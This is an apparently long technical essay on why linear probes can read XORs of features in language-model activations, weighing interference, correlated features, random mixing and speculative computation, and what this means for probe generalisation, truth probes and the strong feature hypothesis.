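Separating the four averages is easier than classifying individual inputs, which scatter around them. Suppose u and v are perpendicular with length 1, and w is perpendicular to both with a small length δ. The best hyperplane for XOR passes only about δ/4 from each average, while a probe for a alone has a margin of 1/2. If δ is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction, the XOR margin is 2.5 standard deviations and the XOR probe is right 99.4% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.05 instead, the same probe is right only 69% of the time, and a probe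 that computed OR would score better at predicting XOR.

A probe can also pool many weak effects. If the interaction shifts each of 400 coordinates by half the standard deviation of that coordinate's noise, and the noise is independent, the combined shift is √400 × 1/2 = 10 standard deviations. That again gives a margin of 2.5. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, an interaction could therefore be hard to see in any single coordinate and still support a nearly perfect probe.

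Some interaction between features is almost inevitable in a nonlinear network, but that does not explain why it was so large, compared with the noise, for pairs as unrelated as a speaker's name and the word "not".

### Shared attention heads and neurons

Hoagy, another commenter on Marks's post, proposed that the interaction is interference. The model computes a and b with some of the same parts, so it computes each one slightly differently when the other is present.

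This could happen in attention heads. A head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It scores each token and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, so more weight on one token means less on the others.

Suppose a head at the final full stop gives the speaker's name a score of 2 and ten other tokens a score of 0. The name's weight is then e²/(e² + 10) = 0.42. If the statement also contains "not", with a score of 2, the name's weight drops to e²/(2e² + 10) = 0.30. A second head gives the name a weight of 0.36 whether or not the statement contains "not". Each head writes the name's weight as a positive number for Alice and a negative number for Bob.

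| Statement | First head | Second head | First minus second | has_alice XOR has_not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, no "not" | 0.42 | 0.36 | +0.06 | 1 |
| Alice, "not" | 0.30 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Bob, no "not" | −0.42 | −0.36 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Bob, "not" | −0.30 | −0.36 | +0.06 | 1 |

The difference between the heads is positive exactly when the XOR is true, although both heads only copy the name. The first head's copy would not be enough by itself, because "not" only shrinks it, so w would be parallel to u. The second head's copy provides a comparison. A model that copies a name through many heads, only some of which respond to "not", would have many such comparisons.

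Neurons produce interactions too. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1/2) outputs 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/2 in the four cases. The last output is 1/2 more than the sum of the middle two, so this neuron contributes to w even though it's a poor AND gate. In general, a ReLU neuron contributes an interaction when a and b both affect its input and their effects can move that input across zero.

For a smooth activation function, the interaction is roughly proportional to the product of the two features' effects on the neuron, so halving both effects reduces the interaction to about a quarter. This would explain why a model might form readable XORs mainly among its most prominent features, as one commenter predicted.

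Training could in principle remove the interference, but Hoagy suggested that a model can fit more computation into the same number of layers if it tolerates some interference. The superposition constructions involve the same tradeoff. An error-correction layer would shrink the interference, and w along with it. Near-perfect XOR probes therefore count slightly against this account if language models correct errors well, though the measured correction was weak.

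The size of the effect is also hard to explain on this account. Hoagy expected the groups to differ only slightly and lie close to the boundary between them, and expected XOR probes to score somewhat above 50% even on small models. Such a score wouldn't test the idea, because a probe for OR can score 75% on XOR. For a probe to get near 100%, the interference has to be about ten times the noise.

### Useful features that correlate with the pair

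Marks gave the most weight to a different explanation, in which the model computes other features that carry information about the combination of a and b but never computes the combination itself.

The simplest case is a pair of features with a natural AND. If a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan", the model would likely benefit from computing "this is Michael Jordan" and storing it along a separate direction. A probe can then compute the XOR as a + b − 2(a AND b), even though the model doesn't need it. The stored feature only has to match the AND on the experimenter's data, not in general.

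A single feature of this kind seems unlikely for "Alice" and "not". But a model may have many features that each occur slightly more or less often when both are present than their separate effects would predict. A probe could add up these weak signals.

Suppose a feature is active on 15% of the inputs with both a and b and on 5% of the inputs in each of the other three groups. Its interaction is 0.10, and because each reading is 0 or 1, the noise is about 0.26. If such features vary independently, the probe needs about 700 of them to reach a total of 10 standard deviations. If each is active on only 6% of the inputs with both, instead of 15%, the probe needs about 50,000. That is nearly ten times the number of dimensions in the activations that Marks probed, so the probe could not read them all independently, and the correlations have to be fairly strong.

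The design of the city experiment makes this harder. Each name preceded both a statement and its negation, so a feature that depends only on the city or the country is equally common in the groups the probe has to tell apart. The helpful features must respond to the name and the negation together, perhaps "Alice is contradicting someone". It's harder still to think of hundreds of features that respond to the combination of "true" and "banana".

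Marks recognised this problem. He thought that the explanation required either many features with the right correlations or a few with strong correlations and very little noise, and that either would be surprising. He preferred it mainly because the alternatives seemed worse. Unlike random mixing, the explanation depends on computation the model learned, so it is consistent with the XOR probe failing on a model with shuffled weights.

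### Random mixing

A network with random weights also combines its inputs nonlinearly, so it may produce readable XORs by accident. Hänni and colleagues prove a version of this for a single ReLU layer with no biases and normally distributed weights. For a fixed number of active features, a width of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough to make the AND of every pair of features readable to within ε. A random layer of this width fails with negligible probability.

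Their readout for a AND b adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. The table shows the mean outputs when the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and no other feature is active.

| Active | Same sign | Opposite signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
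| b only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only a is active, a neuron's weight on b has no effect on its output, so the two groups have the same mean output. When both are active, half of the neurons with same-sign weights have two positive weights, which sum to 1.60 on average, and the other half have two negative weights and output 0, so the group's mean is 0.80. In the other group, the weights partly cancel and the mean is 0.33. Dividing the difference between the two means by 0.47 gives the value of AND.

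The single features are readable in a similar way. When a is present, the neurons with positive weights on a output 0.80 more, on average, than those with negative weights, and when a is absent, the two groups have the same average output. A random layer therefore provides all three terms of the XOR formula without training.

Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain what Marks found. Their theorem implies that a probe can detect a concept that no later computation uses.

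### Two random networks without an XOR

Marks had already tested the random mixing explanation on LLaMA-2-13B and thought the result ruled it out. He shuffled each of the model's weight arrays along its last dimension, which erased what the model had learned but kept many of the weights' basic statistical properties. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not from the shuffled model, since every "Alice" token still starts with the same vector. But the probe for has_alice XOR has_not did no better than the 75% accuracy it could get by predicting OR.

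Fabien Roger, replying to Marks, ran a cleaner simulation. His inputs were lists of values, each −1 or 1, and he treated each value as a feature. He passed the inputs through ten randomly initialised ReLU blocks with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. Probes could not read the XORs of the features unless the features were very redundant, which meant building each input from many copies of a shorter list. Roger noted that features in transformers are often redundant, but perhaps not redundant enough.

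These results seem to contradict the theorem, but the theorem treats the number of active features as fixed, and the signal for AND depends heavily on it. When other features are active, they push most neurons far from the kink, where a ReLU is linear and cannot produce an interaction. The difference of 0.47 in the table falls to about 0.17 with ten active features and 0.05 with a hundred. In general, it shrinks as 1/√s. The noise in the readout, meanwhile, grows as √(s/d), because the active features add variation that averaging over d neurons only partly removes. The signal exceeds the noise only if

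d ≫ s².

This condition is a rough estimate from quantities in the proof, and Hänni and colleagues do not state it. Their appendix gives the final error as √(s/d), but this seems to leave out a division by the shrinking signal. With that division, the error would be s/√d. The two expressions differ only by a constant factor when s is fixed, as it is in the theorem. The appendix also assumes that all inputs have about the same length, or adds layers to make their lengths similar. This matters because a readout scaled to give 1 with two active features would give only about 0.36 with ten.

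Single features don't have this problem. The signal for a stays at 0.80 however many other features are active, because it comes from the linear half of the ReLU, so reading a only requires d to be large compared with s. A random layer can therefore have readable features and unreadable XORs, which is what Marks saw in the shuffled model. For a layer with 5,120 neurons and the readout based on signs, the estimated XOR accuracy is about 98% with four active features and 75% with twelve. The twelve-feature case is roughly comparable to Marks's experiment, since a city statement has around a dozen tokens. The comparison is crude because the shuffled model has many layers and attention heads, and a trained probe can cancel some of the interference that the simple readout leaves in.

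Roger's simulation fits better. Every coordinate of his inputs was −1 or 1, so all of them affected every neuron at once. If a list has d coordinates and no copies, s is about d, so the condition d ≫ s² can't hold. With k copies of each value, only d/k distinct features remain, and the condition becomes k ≫ √d. A list of 1,000 coordinates would need many more than 32 copies of each value. Counting interactions also shows why copies are needed. If n distinct features vary independently, they form about n²/2 pairs, and d activations can't keep more than d interactions separate.

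The shuffled model therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Marks drew. It shows that random weights acting on ordinary token vectors are not enough to make XORs readable, at least for that model and those sentences. But a trained model amplifies some features, suppresses others and copies the important ones through many heads and neurons. This makes the features more redundant and reduces the effective number that share each neuron, so the same accidental mixing could make XORs readable in a trained model even if it doesn't in the shuffled copy.

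Results about random features also depend on how success is defined. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a layer of threshold gates that computes Boolean functions such as AND from features with random directions, on random sparse inputs. It finds that driving the expected number of errors to zero can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability. Many outputs depend on shared readings of the activations, so a rare bad case can make many of them wrong at once. In a test of a probe for a single XOR, such a case would count as one mistake, so good accuracy on that XOR would reveal little about these joint failures.

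### The frozen-layer experiment

A small experiment offers some direct evidence for random mixing. Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob described it in the comments on an early online version of their work. They trained a network with one narrow hidden layer to output the AND of every pair of features, and another to output every XOR. Then they gave the hidden layer new random weights and biases, froze it and trained only the readouts. The errors were about as small as before.

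In the case they showed, with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, nearly all the errors were below 1/4, the smallest worst-case error that a linear readout of the inputs can achieve for AND. They still called the evidence weak, because they had no good standard for how small the errors must be for the network to count as having learned the task. The argument behind the theorem on random layers came after this experiment.

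The experiment used networks with one hidden layer and features that the experimenters supplied, so it doesn't conflict with the shuffled LLaMA result. But it suggests that training only the readouts of a small network can be enough to recover the ANDs and XORs.

### Computing more than the model needs

The remaining possibility is that XORs are useful after all. Shah suggested that a model combines everything with "not", but this does little to explain has_true XOR has_banana. Marks argued that, for that pair, the model would have to have learned a general procedure, "compute lots of XORs", and be applying it regardless of which results it will use.

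The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed a reason for such a procedure. A transformer's early layers run before the model has determined what the text requires, and they have no memory from earlier steps to guide them. Computing many arbitrary combinations early may therefore be useful, because later layers can select the ones that suit the prompt. Gwern compared this to reservoir computing, a technique in which a fixed random network produces many nonlinear signals and only the readout is trained. The idea also fits a pattern Gwern saw in interpretability research, in which models first retrieve everything that might be relevant and then discard most of it.

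Computing XORs in case a later layer needs them might take up only a modest amount of the model's capacity. Marks originally worried that each XOR would need its own direction and so use up that capacity, but a layer that computes universal AND makes all pairwise XORs readable without giving each one its own neuron. A later layer could use any of them immediately.

One commenter doubted Gwern's premise that early layers have only local information, since attention heads can attend to all previous tokens from the first layer on. Marks considered a version in which the first few layers compute all XORs and later layers compute new features only when there is a reason to. This could explain combinations of individual words, such as has_alice XOR has_not, but it doesn't easily explain has_alice XOR label, because the model has to compute whether a statement is true before it can combine that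 with the speaker's name.

Usefulness and accident both predict that XORs become less readable as they combine more features, so only the steepness of the decline might distinguish the two accounts. Accidental interactions should fade with each added feature. If two features of size 1 have an interaction of size 0.1, that interaction should interact with a third feature at a size of only about 0.01. Shah pointed out that XORs of many features are also less useful, so a model that learns only what helps would have little reason to compute them. A model that computes XORs indiscriminately could instead combine them with each other and produce exponentially many.

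### How to tell the explanations apart

Hoagy suggested looking for XORs in a small model trained on a task where computing them doesn't help. Varying the model's width would make the test more informative, because the explanations predict different changes in the size of w relative to the noise.

| Explanation | Before training | After training | In a wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons and heads | Weak | Stronger | Weaker, as features need to share less |
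| Correlated useful features | Absent | Present only if the task uses related combinations | Little change |
| Random mixing | Present if few features are active | Depends on how redundant the features become | Stronger |
| Speculative computation | Absent | Present if training rewards adapting to new prompts | The same or stronger |

In a language model, removing the interaction would be the more decisive test. Researchers could estimate w for a pair of features and subtract it from the activations whenever both features are present. The four averages would then form a parallelogram again, with the average effects of a and b unchanged. Researchers would then measure how well the model predicts the text that follows.

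If the interaction is accidental, removing it should do no more harm than subtracting a random vector of the same size. If the model uses that XOR, removing the interaction should make its predictions worse on ordinary text. On Gwern's account, removal should do little harm on ordinary text but worsen performance when a prompt sets up a new task that depends on the combination, such as examples labelled by whether exactly one of two words appears. Removing the interaction for a single pair might have too small an effect to measure, so the experiment would probably have to cover many pairs at once.

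Gwern's account also predicts that XORs without a use should disappear as a model approaches perfect prediction, and that they should be rarer in models trained to be sparse and in smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. But features in a smaller model have to share neurons more, so if interference makes XORs readable, they should be easier to read in these smaller models.

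## If XORs are readable, why do linear probes work on new data?

Researchers often train a probe on one kind of text and use it on another, for example training a positive-sentiment probe on film reviews and then using it to classify product reviews. Such probes often still work, and their accuracy falls gradually as the new text becomes less like the training text. But Marks noticed that if XORs are readable, it seems that almost any change of subject should reduce a probe's accuracy to chance.

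### A feature that never varies in training

Suppose we train a probe for a on data where b is always absent. For example, the data could be film reviews, where a is "positive" and b is "about a product". When b is 0, a XOR b equals a, so the directions for a and a XOR b both separate the classes. On product reviews, b is 1 and a XOR b is the opposite of a. A probe that used only the direction for a would still classify these reviews correctly, but one that used only the XOR direction would get every review wrong.

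Training produces a probe that mixes the direction for a with the XOR direction. Suppose all the directions are perpendicular, and the activations are +1 along the direction for a when a is present and −1 when it is absent. Along the XOR direction, they are +r when the XOR is true and −r when it is false. The training classes then lie at (1, r) and (−1, −r), and the best weights are proportional to (1, r).

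- In training, an example with a scores 1 × 1 + r × r = 1 + r².
- When b is present too, the XOR is false, and the score is 1 × 1 − r × r = 1 − r².

If the two directions are equally salient, r is 1 and the second score is 0. The probe then has no information about a on the new data, so its accuracy is 50%. Any two datasets differ in some feature, so if models represented all XORs this strongly, probes would almost never work outside their training data.

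### How faint does the XOR have to be?

Rohin Shah suggested two reasons a linear probe might still work on new data if the XOR direction is less salient than the basic one. Training might ignore the XOR direction almost entirely, although he guessed that this wasn't the explanation. The calculation supports his guess, because the XOR's weight falls only in proportion to r. Alternatively, the direction for a might outweigh the reversed XOR, so the probe would still be right but less confident.

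To see how well this works, we can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction.

| r | Accuracy with b absent, as in training | Accuracy with b present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | over 99.9% | 8.3% |

At r = 0.5, using the XOR raises the probe's training accuracy by one percentage point and lowers its accuracy on the new data by almost seven. Above r = 1, the probe is wrong more often than right on the new data. Testing on held-out examples that also lack b would not reveal this, because accuracy without b (first column) rises with r while accuracy on the new data (second column) falls.

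The table assumes balanced classes, perpendicular directions and equal, independent noise. The assumption about noise matters most. Let A be the number of noise standard deviations by which a readout of a alone clears its cut-off, and let X be the same number for the XOR. A probe trained without b then clears its cut-off on the new data by

(A² − X²) / √(A² + X²)

standard deviations. In the row for r = 0.5, A is 2 and X is 1. If we halve the noise along the XOR direction, X becomes 2 and accuracy drops to 50%, although the XOR is as faint as before. A probe leans on whatever is clear relative to the noise, so low salience is not enough to make an XOR harmless.

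The formula also shows that XOR probes can be nearly perfect while probes for a single feature still work on new data. With X = 2.5, a probe reads the XOR with 99.4% accuracy. If A = 5, a probe for feature a that was trained only on examples without b is still right more than 99.9% of the time when b is present.

Newgas proposed a related explanation based on the small network trained on universal AND. Reading an XOR from that network takes larger weights than reading a single feature, so a probe with a penalty on large weights should favour the single feature. We can test this with the four classes of neurons described earlier, ignoring other active features. We weight each neuron by how much its output changes when a appears alone, then add up the weighted outputs. If we scale this sum to be 0 with neither feature and 1 with only a, it is 0.48 with only b and 1.35 with both.

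Adding a therefore still raises the score by 0.87 when b is present, so the XOR does little damage. But b raises the score too, because many neurons respond positively to both features. An example with only b scores just below the cut-off of 0.5, so a little noise would cause the probe to misclassify it. This second kind of failure comes from overlap between the directions for a and b, and would occur without any XOR.

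### What happened when Marks changed the speaker or added "not"

Among Marks's principal components, has_not and has_alice both appeared well before their XOR, which suggests that basic features are more salient. One reader tentatively doubted that the difference was large enough to explain why probes generalise. The order of the components doesn't determine the value of r, and it is even less informative about how clear each feature is relative to the noise.

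Transfer tests, which train a probe on one group of inputs and apply it to another, are more direct. Marks trained a probe for truth on statements that began with "Alice:" and found that it worked well on statements that began with "Bob:". The XOR of speaker and truth was also readable, but it evidently didn't affect the probe enough to prevent this transfer. Probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

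We should expect the model to represent the XOR of has_not and truth strongly because it tracks whether the city and country match, whereas the XOR of speaker and truth has no obvious use.

Later research on negation supports this reading. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximated a model's activations as

μ + tG + tpP.

Here μ is the average for the topic and sentence form, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. G and P are directions. The product tp is +1 for true plain statements and false negated ones, which are the cases where has_not XOR label is 1. P is therefore an XOR direction, which Bürger and colleagues call a polarity-sensitive truth direction. A probe trained on plain statements learns G + P, but the correct direction for negated statements is G − P.

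In LLaMA3-8B, they found that G ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 across both sentence forms. P had an AUROC near 1 on plain statements and near 0 on negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports an even clearer reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The truth directions for the two kinds of statement had a cosine of −0.415. If G and P are perpendicular, this cosine equals (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), so r is about 1.6 and the XOR is more salient than truth. The result comes from one small model, but it fits the calculation well.

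The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUROC on negated statements was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the probe transferred well in the middle layers. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and G for about 10%, which gives an r of almost 2. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 G was larger. The probe reverses where r is well above 1 and recovers as r falls, as the calculation predicts.

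Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes mainly capture whether a sentence is negated. But none of the plain statements are negated, so negation alone can't separate the true ones from the false ones. More likely, the early layers represent whether the city and country match, and the model computes truth from that later. In that case truth is itself an XOR of match and negation, and the model makes it more salient than the match, so XORs are not always faint.

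*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesises that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. However, its test counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which in the simple calculation only requires r to be below 1, so a probe can pass and still make many mistakes.

### An ordinary spurious correlation?

Marks considered this a new reason for probes to fail. He had already worried about features that correlate with the label. For example, China has many large cities, so a truth probe trained on a carelessly built dataset might learn to associate "China" with true statements. But b is constant in the training data, so it correlates with nothing, and a researcher would not normally expect it to affect the probe. If XORs are readable, the training data must vary in every feature the model represents.

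Shah answered that similar failures occur without XORs. In an experiment he and his colleagues had described earlier, an agent learned to play a simple game in which monsters were almost always present. When it then played a version without monsters, it still collected shields it no longer needed. Marks attributed this to an ordinary correlation between collecting shields and high scores in training. He predicted that the agent would ignore shields if they had not been useful in training, even with monsters present.

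Marks conceded that one could also describe his case as a spurious correlation between a and a XOR b. Shah said he would describe it exactly that way and saw no reason for a sharp distinction. Marks still thought the practical problem was different, because he could not see how to control for every Boolean function of every unwanted feature.

Shah seems right about the statistics. The remedy is simpler than Marks feared, because we don't have to control each XOR separately. If b is present in half the training examples and independent of a, then a XOR b is true equally often whether or not a is present, so it no longer helps the probe. If every other feature is also present in half the examples, and all the features are independent, the same holds for XORs of a with any combination of them. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Max Tegmark had already found that training on statements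 together with their opposites made probes generalise better.

But this remedy requires researchers to know which features to vary, and they can easily miss one. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the probes trained on the two versions had almost perpendicular directions, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was present. A meaningless sentence in place of the question also changed the direction, though less. Estimation error may explain some of the difference between directions, since each probe had 4,096 weights and only about 1,100 training examples for these tasks, but it is a less likely explanation for the loss of accuracy.

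### Many constant features at once

Many features are constant in a real training set, and the effects of their XORs with a can add up. Suppose there are 100 constant features, and the XOR of each with a has r = 0.1. Each XOR adds 0.01 to the training score, but together they add 1, as much as a itself. If ten of the features change in the new data, the score falls from 2 to 1.8. If all 100 change, it falls to 0. Even faint XORs could therefore make a probe fail if enough of the constant features change, though changing a few would have little effect.

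XORs of more than two features make the problem worse. If k features are constant in training, a can be XORed with any subset of them, which gives 2ᵏ directions, including the one for a itself, that agree on the training data. Changing one of those k features in the new data reverses half of the directions. If all are equally salient, the two halves cancel and the probe performs at chance, even if every other feature stays the same.

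However, such XORs should be fainter, whether they arise by accident or because they are useful. Shah called the accidental case the decay postulate. He also suggested two ways a model could end up with fainter derived features without tracking which features are basic. It might use larger weights for basic features, or store derived features where there is more interference.

We can put this decay into the calculation by multiplying the amplitude by r for each feature that joins the XOR. If j of the constant features change, the probe's score is multiplied by

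((1 − r²) / (1 + r²))ʲ.

Ten changes leave 82% of the score when r = 0.1, but only 0.6% when r = 0.5. The model therefore matches the gradual decline that researchers usually see only if pairwise XORs already have low salience. Marks tested only pairs, so his results don't show how quickly salience falls for larger combinations.

### What a truth probe may have learned

XORs can also mislead researchers when the training data are varied, if an XOR of simple features predicts the label. In Marks's example, from the original experiments on CCS, each prompt contained a film review and a claim about whether its sentiment was positive or negative. The probe had to detect whether the claim was correct, which depends on the XOR of the review's sentiment and the claimed sentiment. Marks had always been surprised that this worked, because the models were small and he doubted that they understood such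 prompts.

Suppose one word-level feature is whether the review contains "great" and another is whether the claim contains "positive". Neither alone helps predict whether the claim is correct, because half the claims are correct whether or not the feature is present. Their XOR does help, because it is true when "great" appears and the claim is "negative", or when "great" is missing and the claim is "positive", and in both cases the claim is probably wrong.

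If "great" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, this single XOR separates correct from incorrect claims with 65% accuracy. A linear probe could do better by combining the XORs for "awesome", "boring" and many other words. The probe would have learned only which words go together, so it would look like a truth detector but fail on statements about geography.

Researchers therefore can't rule out a shortcut by checking that no single word predicts the label. High accuracy doesn't rule one out either. According to Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, a rich enough set of features allows accurate linear readouts even if the features are random. Klindt studies vision models and proposes, among other checks, testing whether the probe still works on data unlike its training set.

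The choice of probe can affect the result of such a check. Bürger and colleagues trained several probes on equal numbers of plain and negated statements, then tested them on 104 clear lies and honest replies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct produced in role-playing scenarios.

| Probe | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on lies and honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference between the class averages | 92.2% | 90.5% |
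| Only the general truth and polarity directions | 93.9% | 93.8% |

Logistic regression was the most accurate of the three probes on new topics and the least accurate on the role-playing replies. The XOR of truth and negation can't explain this, because all three probes were trained on equal numbers of both kinds of statement. But logistic regression can give a large weight to a faint direction if there is little noise along it, and some of those directions may be interactions with features that were constant in the training statements. This explanation is tentative, because the test was small and logistic regression's accuracy varied by about 8 percentage points between training runs.

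## Do these results support the strong feature hypothesis or inflate its list of features?

According to the strong feature hypothesis, a long enough list of directions, each with its own meaning, describes everything a network computes. Computation in superposition makes this easier to believe, because it shows how a network could do logic using only sparse features with directions. Linearly readable XORs make the hypothesis less attractive, because a list of everything a probe can read would be absurdly long.

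### Nonlinear steps between linear features

An obvious objection to the hypothesis is that networks are nonlinear. In the comments on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith wrote that a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions would be evidence against it. A commenter asked whether a transformer's neuron layers weren't straightforward examples. Smith agreed that this was the most natural reading, but added that *Toy Models of Superposition* had introduced another, in which these layers perform approximate operations on feature directions and whatever doesn't fit behaves like noise.

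The universal AND layer is an example of that second reading, and it shows that nonlinear neurons are not evidence against linear features. Weighted sums can read both its input features and its output ANDs, while the ReLUs in between compute the nonlinear step. These readings include some interference, but Hänni and colleagues prove a limit on its size. With error correction, a deep network can compute a whole sparse circuit this way, and the value of every gate can be read along a direction.

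The same commenter worried that the hypothesis rules out little if the steps between features can be arbitrarily nonlinear. In the constructions, it does rule out many networks, because every value must be readable to within ε at each stage. But the constructions only prove that networks meeting this condition can exist, and the evidence that language models resemble them is still indirect.

The results also show how the list of features can grow too long. Suppose a circuit has 10,000 features and needs 10,000 of their pairwise ANDs. If an engineer computes these with a universal AND layer, nearly 50 million ANDs become readable, about 5,000 for each one the circuit needs. The engineer knows which ones the circuit needs, but a researcher with probes would find them all. So even a network built to satisfy the strong hypothesis can have far more readable functions than features.

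### How long could the list get?

A set of m features has m(m − 1)/2 pairwise XORs. Marks's strongest claim is that models represent the XOR of any two features they represent. Under this claim, the XORs are represented features too, so applying it repeatedly gives the XOR of every group of features, called a parity. Including the single features, there are 2ᵐ − 1 parities. That is 1,048,575 for 20 features and a 3,011-digit number for 10,000.

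No layer can hold all of these features clearly. To see why, suppose the features are independent and each is present in half the inputs. We can measure how accurate a linear readout is by its explained variance, R², which is 1 for a perfect readout and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average.

1. Write +1 for an absent feature and −1 for a present one. The product of two features is then −1 exactly when one of them is present without the other, so the product is their XOR.
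2. The XORs of two different pairs are uncorrelated. For example, the product of AB and AC is BC, because A² = 1, and BC averages to 0. The XORs therefore behave like perpendicular vectors of length 1.
3. Apart from the constant, the functions that a weighted sum of d activations can produce form a space of at most d dimensions. The best R² for an XOR is the squared length of its projection onto that space.
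4. Choose perpendicular functions of length 1 that span the space. An XOR's squared projection is the sum of its squared overlaps with them. Because the XORs are perpendicular to one another, their squared overlaps with any one of these functions add up to at most 1. There are at most d such functions, so the R² values of all the XORs add up to at most d.

The average R² is therefore at most

d / [m(m − 1)/2].

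With 200 features there are 19,900 pairwise XORs. In a layer with 5,120 activations, the size Marks probed, a linear readout can explain at most 26% of the XORs' variance on average. For the 1,313,400 three-way XORs, the limit is 0.4%. Shi and colleagues give the same ratio of width to number of features for activations that are weighted sums of those features. The argument above doesn't need that assumption, so it holds however the network computes its activations.

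If the noise in a readout is normally distributed, an R² of 26% corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%, and an accuracy of 99.4% requires an R² of 86%. Readouts from a layer of 5,120 activations could then reach 99.4% accuracy on every pairwise XOR for at most 109 independent, balanced features.

### Right answers with little explained variance

However, a probe can predict a feature better than chance from a sum that explains none of the feature's variance. For example, a probe that computes OR by applying a cut-off to a + b predicts a balanced XOR with 75% accuracy. The sum itself explains none of the XOR's variance because it averages 1 whether the XOR is true or false. It is always 1 when the XOR is true, and 0 or 2 equally often when the XOR is false.

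This is much more pronounced in Universal AND because its inputs are sparse. In the layer with 10,000 features and 10,000 neurons, when three random features are active, both members of a typical pair are active on about one input in 17 million. But on about one input in six, other features make at least one of the pair's 25 shared neurons fire, and the readout gives a small wrong value such as 0.04. These errors are so much more common than the AND that they account for almost all the variation in the readout.

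Even after the best rescaling, the readout explains only about 0.02% of the AND's variance, which is also the ratio of 10,000 neurons to 50 million ANDs. But a cut-off at 1/2 removes the small errors and almost always gives the right answer, including on the rare inputs where the AND is true. The variance bound is compatible with the theorem because the theorem limits the size of each error, while R² measures the errors relative to the AND's variance, which is tiny because the AND is rarely true.

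This isn't possible with balanced features. A balanced feature has a variance of 1/4, so a readout that is always within 1/4 of the right value explains at least 75% of that variance. To read every pairwise XOR this accurately, a layer would need at least three-quarters as many neurons as there are XORs.

The bound is consistent with Marks's result holding for every pair he might have tested. It applies when all the features vary independently at once, and his experiments varied only a few. A layer could pass such a test for each pair in turn while its other features are mostly absent, as the universal AND layer can.

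Even with a cut-off, linear probes cannot classify parities of every size once there are enough features. Forster's theorem, a result from communication complexity, implies that d activations can make all the parities of m features linearly separable only if d + 1 is at least 2^(m/2), provided the features occur in every combination. With 5,120 activations, this allows at most 24 features. With more freely varying features than the activations allow, there must be XORs that no linear probe classifies perfectly, so Marks's strongest claim cannot hold for every number of features.

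### What Smith argued

Smith's essay discusses neither XOR nor computation in superposition, but its objections to long catalogues of features apply to both.

Smith's clearest example is a model that represents coloured shapes, with one feature for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes. Six features describe this model, but a large enough sparse autoencoder may learn nine, one for each combination such as "red circle". With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the numbers would be 200 and 10,000. The longer list is more specific, but it hides that colour and shape combine freely. Smith compares it to the number system of Funes, a character in a Borges story who remembers everything and gives every number its own name. He also cites a paper by Leo Gao for the extreme case, in which an autoencoder could learn a separate direction for every data point. Listing every readable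 XOR as a feature would similarly hide how the model's features combine.

Smith also argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. When he studied how small language models handle relative clauses, he found autoencoder features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these features appeared to have a more specific meaning in the examples that activated them most strongly, but Smith didn't think this changed their role in the circuit he was studying. If use determines meaning, an XOR that no later computation uses has no meaning for the network, even if a probe can read it accurately.

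His third objection is that a list of directions may leave things out. He takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program represents the rule for how knights move explicitly if the rule is written down inside it, and tacitly if it has only a collection of circuits that together produce legal knight moves. When AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, picks one move over another after a long search, the reason may not be stored anywhere inside it. A list of directions would miss such knowledge, but a list of everything readable would include functions that the network doesn't use.

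Smith suggests that circuits may be the primary objects and that features may sometimes be only a residue of what circuits compute. He did not have XORs in mind, but XORs fit this description well if they arise because two features share neurons or attention heads.

The discussion came closest to XOR when a commenter wondered whether statistical query dimension could make the distinction between explicit and tacit representation precise. This dimension measures how hard a family of functions is to learn by counting how many of them are nearly uncorrelated with one another. Parities are the standard example of a hard family because they are uncorrelated with one another, which is also why the variance bound restricts them so severely. Smith thought the measure would not help, because it describes a task, while whether a representation is explicit or tacit depends on how a particular system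 carries out that task.

In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He had come to think that any version in which each feature stands for one concept fails because it leads to an infinite regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He thought it more defensible to claim only that directions are the model's main internal format, without claiming anything about what they mean, but he remained sceptical of that too.

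### Two lists with the same content

Let c = a XOR b. Since c is 1 exactly when a and b differ, we can recover b from the other two:

b = a XOR c.

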